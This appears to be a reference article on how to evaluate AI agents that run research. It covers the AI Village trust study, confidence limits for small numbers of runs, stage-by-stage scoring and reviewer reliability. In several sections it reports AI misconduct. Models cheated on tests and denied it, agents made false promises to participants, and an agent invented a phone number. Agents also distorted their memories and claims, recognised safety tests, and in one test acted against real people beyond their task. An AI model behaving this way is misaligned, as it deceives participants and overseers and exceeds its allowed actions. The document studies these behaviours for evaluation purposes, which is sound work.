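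In AI research, the gap that Tekofsky saw in September 2025 has largely closed. Given a problem and a score, current models choose experiments about as well as experts or better, and they write most of the code. They do less well earlier in a study, when they have to judge which question matters or work out how to measure something.

This weakness differs from the one that ruined the trust study, where the agents knew what they wanted to compare but never built the comparison. None of these tests checks for that mistake in an experiment on people. The scores in *TasteVal* and AutoExperiment depend on whether a program works, so an agent that leaves out an essential part will usually see a bad score or an error and can try again. A survey without random assignment produces neither. The closest evidence on newer agents is still the village's research goal of May 2026, in which the agents did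 build their experimental conditions, though not for human participants.

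## How to score such trials as measures of research capability

The clearest evidence that agents may leave the conditions out of an experiment on people comes from a single run, the AI Village's trial of September 2025, so it supports only limited conclusions about agents in general.

### What one run can establish

Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of completing a study properly. It will then fail n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

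p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails its only run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 95%, because an agent that succeeds 19 times out of 20 would still fail a single run 5% of the time. After ten failures in ten runs, the limit falls to about 26%. If every run succeeds, the same reasoning gives a lower limit on the success rate.

| Runs | Upper limit if all fail | Lower limit if all succeed |
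|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 29 | 10% | 90% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

The six agents in the trust study count as one run, because they shared a plan and a single form. A more recent trial also has very few runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. With two failures in two attempts, the upper limit on the agents' success rate is still 78%.

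One failure still makes it more likely that the agents are unreliable. Suppose someone initially thought the agents were equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 10%. Failure is nine times as likely at the lower rate, so after one failure this person should be 90% sure that the lower rate is the true one. But that result depends heavily on the two rates they assumed.

Some conclusions don't need repeated runs. For example, the survey had no experimental conditions, and a pilot with three agents failed to reveal this. The designers of the next trial can check for that mistake even if they don't know how common it is.

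### A fundraiser with better agents and less money

A result can also depend on factors besides the agents' ability. Tekofsky lists four in her review of the Village's first year. The Village has only one copy of each model, with its own memory. Its scaffold is very general, and most goals required agents to use a computer through its screen, which the models of early 2025 did badly. Agents also influence each other, sometimes for the better. In a contest to play the most games, some copied the others by playing games those agents were winning, and scored higher than they would have alone.

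The Village has also twice given agents the goal of raising money for charity, a year apart. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the 2025 agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 in total. In 2026 much more capable agents raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. A score based only on money raised would rate the newer agents about a quarter as good.

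AI Village attributes the drop mainly to its audience. In 2025, the viewers who talked to the agents in the group chat and helped them were also the main source of donations. By 2026, only agents could write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

Other things had changed too. The money now went to Doctors Without Borders, and the agents needed approval before contacting strangers. For weeks they also had the wrong target, because they mistook a $232 figure on an old page for the previous year's total. Chance may also have played a part, since there were so few donors that one more $500 gift would have nearly doubled the total.

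We can't tell from two campaigns how much each of these changes mattered. To compare the agents themselves, the organisers would have to run old and new models in the same weeks, under the same rules and with similar audiences. The trust study has the same problem, since some of its 39 participants may already have been following the Village. Given the same instructions, today's agents might recruit fewer people and still be better researchers.

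### Eight stages in a row

An experiment with human participants can be divided into eight stages: question, design, instrument, permission and consent, recruitment, data collection, analysis, and write-up. If an agent gets each stage right 90% of the time and the stages are independent, it gets all eight right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If it gets each stage right 99% of the time, it gets all eight right 92% of the time. So a modest improvement at every stage can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which would look like a sudden jump on a test that records only the final outcome.

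One unreliable stage can sharply lower an agent's overall success rate, even if it does well at the others. An agent that is 99% reliable at seven stages and 50% reliable at the eighth completes only 47% of its studies. Checks between stages can raise the rate. If an agent is 90% reliable at each of the eight stages, and someone catches half the failures at each stage in time to repair them, reliability per stage rises to 95% and the overall success rate rises from 43% to 66%.

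In practice the stages probably aren't independent. An agent that is 90% reliable at each stage completes 90% of its studies if its failures at every stage fall in the same runs, but only 20% if no run has more than one failure. Testing the stages separately therefore can't fully replace running whole studies.

### A protocol for the next trial

Evaluators should start by writing down what they want to measure and what they expect. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents' papers would deserve at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed all the engineering. Without the survey, the team could easily have believed afterwards that it had expected the agents to complete it.

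Each stage then gets its own score, based on what the agent had to work with at that point, so that one early mistake doesn't lower every later score. An agent can competently analyse a faulty dataset, for example, or honestly report a failed experiment.

The evaluators should also log every human intervention, with its time and reason. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* does this for a trial in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash, and the fifth came after the agent lost track of login details it already had. But the paper's survey of other trials describes the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", even though the organisers sent three messages in the trust study alone to stop the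 agents from misleading participants.

Before launch, someone who didn't build the instrument should fill in the live version and export the data. In the trust study, a single test entry would have shown that the form didn't record a condition. Checking that all 18 conditions worked would have taken longer, since a tester needs about 63 entries on average to see all of them if the form picks one at random each time. It would be easier to give the tester a link to each condition and use random entries only to check the assignment.

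#### Checking what agents report

Agents' own reports are not enough evidence that they did the work. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. An agent's memory can be wrong too. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how an organiser told Gemini 3 Pro that the bugs it kept reporting were its own mistakes. Gemini asked a human volunteer to reproduce them, and the volunteer couldn't. Gemini then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the organiser.

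False claims can also become more precise as agents repeat them. Heifer International rejected the agents' benefits tool during one campaign, but Kozobarich found that by the end of it the agents were telling people the tool had cut Heifer's manual screening time by 90%. Someone checking that claim would need the charity's original email, because several agents' notes contained the same error.

Even a true result can be misleading about an agent's ability. In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. A table of results would have credited those agents with playing well. In a study of people, an auditor should therefore compare the write-up with the recruitment platform's records, the exported answers and the analysis code. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented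 results, and the agents made checking easy by supplying code to reproduce every result in their papers.

#### Repeats, scaffolds and human baselines

Repeated runs should start with an empty memory, so that one copy's old mistakes don't affect them all. They should also cover several research questions, because an agent may do well on one topic by luck.

Rerunning a trial in a different scaffold, the software around the model, tests whether the scaffold caused a failure. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main trials with Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. They then repeated one with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault specific to OpenClaw a less likely explanation. But if the result had improved, it would have been unclear whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. A factorial design, with both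 models run in both scaffolds, would separate the two effects.

A human baseline shows how hard the task is. For the benchmark RE-Bench, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts (568 hours of work) by 61 experts at seven machine-learning problems. A baseline for the trust study could be smaller, with ten students working 30 hours each (300 hours in total) without a budget or an ethics board. It would also test Tekofsky's claim that beginners often make similar mistakes. But ten students may be too few for a clear comparison. If seven of ten students and two of ten agents ran a valid experiment, an exact test would give a two-sided p-value of about .07.

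Evaluators can test the agent's survey and analysis together by checking whether it recovers a known effect. They could program simulated participants to trust a confident adviser half a standard deviation more than a hesitant one, and have them take the agent's survey. With 126 participants, even a perfect agent would miss this effect in one run out of five, so evaluators should compare the agent's report with what a correct analysis of the same data would find. In other runs, they should set the true effect to zero and check whether the agent reports one anyway.

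A system that searches for theories should also be tested on questions that were not in its own experiments. Prystawski and colleagues scored Auto-Psych's recovered theories over all possible questions, because a theory can fit the system's experiments and still be wrong about other questions.

### The September 2025 trial as a worked example

The table applies the stage scores to the trust study. The scores are this reference's own, not AI Digest's, and are based on the published accounts by Tekofsky and AI Digest. A proper audit would need the full logs and the original form.

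| Stage | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pass | The agents chose a topic that an experiment could test |
| Design | Partial | It compared conditions, but needed more people and resources than the agents had |
| Instrument | Fail | The survey had no conditions, and the pilot didn't reveal this |
| Permission and consent | Fail | The agents made false promises until the organisers objected |
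| Recruitment | Partial | The agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, and the methods the organisers had suggested worked best |
| Data collection | Partial | The form saved the answers, but the organisers had to pay for more than ten |
| Analysis | No score | The agents had no groups to compare |
| Write-up | Pass | The final report described the failure |

Counting each partial score as half a point would give the agents an average of 50% on the seven scored stages, even though the experiment couldn't answer the research question. Averaging lets a high score on one stage offset a low score on another, but good recruitment can't make up for a survey without experimental conditions. It is better to report the stage scores separately and state whether the whole study was valid.

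Some of the scores are debatable. A strict scorer might fail the design because the agents couldn't carry it out. Another might give the write-up only partial credit because the agents spent part of the final session documenting a bug that was probably their own mistake. So two people should score each trial separately and report where they disagree.

The trial fell short of the protocol's remaining steps because it had one run, one scaffold and no human baseline, and nobody tested the survey with simulated participants who followed a known rule. The missing experimental conditions are the most useful problem to test first, because evaluators can do so without recruiting anyone. They could give a current agent the 2025 instructions, tell it to stop when its survey is ready, and check whether the survey assigns participants to conditions. If 29 fresh runs all passed, the agent's success rate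 on this step would probably be at least 90%.

### Long trials and repeatable benchmarks

The Village is what *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* calls an open-world evaluation. In such a test, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people may help it with incidental obstacles. Evaluators assess the agent by reading its logs instead of computing one score. Tekofsky is one of the paper's many co-authors, so the paper isn't an outside assessment of the Village.

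Benchmark scores may overstate what agents can do, because developers can train models to do well on any task precise enough for automatic scoring, and test questions may leak into training data. Scores can also understate it, because an able agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA, and nobody can step in by hand across hundreds of tasks. A long trial can put more money and attention into a single attempt, so it may show what agents will soon be able to do routinely.

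Long trials also reveal behaviour that a final score would not reflect. In the App Store trial, Apple approved the app although its sound switch did nothing. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and that it had cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour by changing how it checked on the review.

Benchmarks are better than open-world trials for comparing agents, because every agent attempts the same tasks and repeated runs show how much results vary by chance. In an open-world trial, two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. The internet also changes, so next year's agent may find last year's solution online. Experts need a lot of time to interpret long trials, and may still overlook something in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

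In research on people, a long trial can reveal a mistake that nobody thought to test for, as the trust study did, and a benchmark can then measure how often agents make it. The benchmark will probably become less informative over time, because developers can train models to add random assignment whenever a task resembles the test. Evaluators would then need another long trial to look for new mistakes.

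### What expert reviewers can miss

Journals and conferences judge research by its written report. Scoring agents the same way may be unreliable, because peer review is inconsistent even for human work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

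Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for computing. At least one of the original researchers then reviewed the result. These reviewers had spent months on the question, and the agent couldn't find their answer online.

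The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with promising ideas similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had also asked AI reviewers for comments. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

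The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The evaluators may also have been biased. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over how fast AI will advance, and say they want future core teams to include people who disagree with them. Such trials could easily be improved by including a human-written paper on the same question and not telling the reviewers which is which. The human-written paper would also help test the AI reviewers. One that ran inside the agents' scaffold never recommended acceptance, but it may be equally harsh about good papers.

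The team found the first versions of these two papers so hard to read that it asked the agents to rewrite them, and the experts still complained about the prose. An agent that writes well could make a flawed experiment look sound. If the trust study's agents had written a clear paper describing 18 conditions, a power calculation and a plausible result, a reviewer who saw only the paper couldn't have told that every participant had filled in the same form.

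Reviewers of an agent's study should get the live instrument, the raw data and the code as well as the manuscript, and should score validity separately from clarity. Evaluators could also test the reviewers by including studies with a known fault, such as a missing condition, and counting how many reviewers find it.

### Agents that suspect they are in a simulation

On the last day of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning had the correct date but wrongly described the Village as a simulation: "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation." Tekofsky reports that early-2025 agents sometimes mistook themselves for humans who could attend their own events, whereas later agents more often assume they are in training or a test.

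Kozobarich and Horwitz also observed Gemini 3 Pro suspecting that it was being tested and referring to a "simulated 2025". They suggest it has trouble accepting that time has passed since its training data ended. They also think a smaller model may rewrite Gemini's reasoning before viewers see it, so the exact words are weak evidence of what Gemini believed. But *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports the same behavior outside the Village. When asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the model treated the text as fiction in its reasoning because of the date.

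Other models besides Gemini show this tendency. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The findings came from Neo Research and also covered Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K2.6 was one of the agents in the Village's own research project that May.

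Whether an agent thinks it is being tested may not matter much in a test of skill. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. It matters more in tests of whether a model behaves as people want, because the model may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching.

An experiment on people tests both an agent's ability and its honesty. An agent that recruits 100 participants has shown that it can recruit, but if it was honest with them, it may have been because it expected to be graded. An agent that thinks the participants are fictional might see no harm in promising money it doesn't have or making up missing data. The published accounts don't suggest that such a belief caused the false promises in the trust study. A simpler explanation is that the agents misjudged what they could offer. Tekofsky thinks they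 weren't aware enough of their own situation to design a study they could carry out.

Hiding a test from capable agents is difficult, so the team that ran the App Store trial told its agent it was being tested. The team also told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and thinks this may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number. In a study with real participants, the instructions should therefore say that the people are real, and the scoring should penalise a false statement more than a request for help.

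Instructions may still fail, and even a test can affect real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported that August, in which agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access and added monitoring during each run.

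An experiment on people could have similar protections. Software could hold every recruitment message and consent form until a person approved it, and someone could have the power to stop the study at any time. These measures would work whatever the agent believed about the participants. Evaluators could still score the agent's honesty by reading the drafts it submitted for approval.
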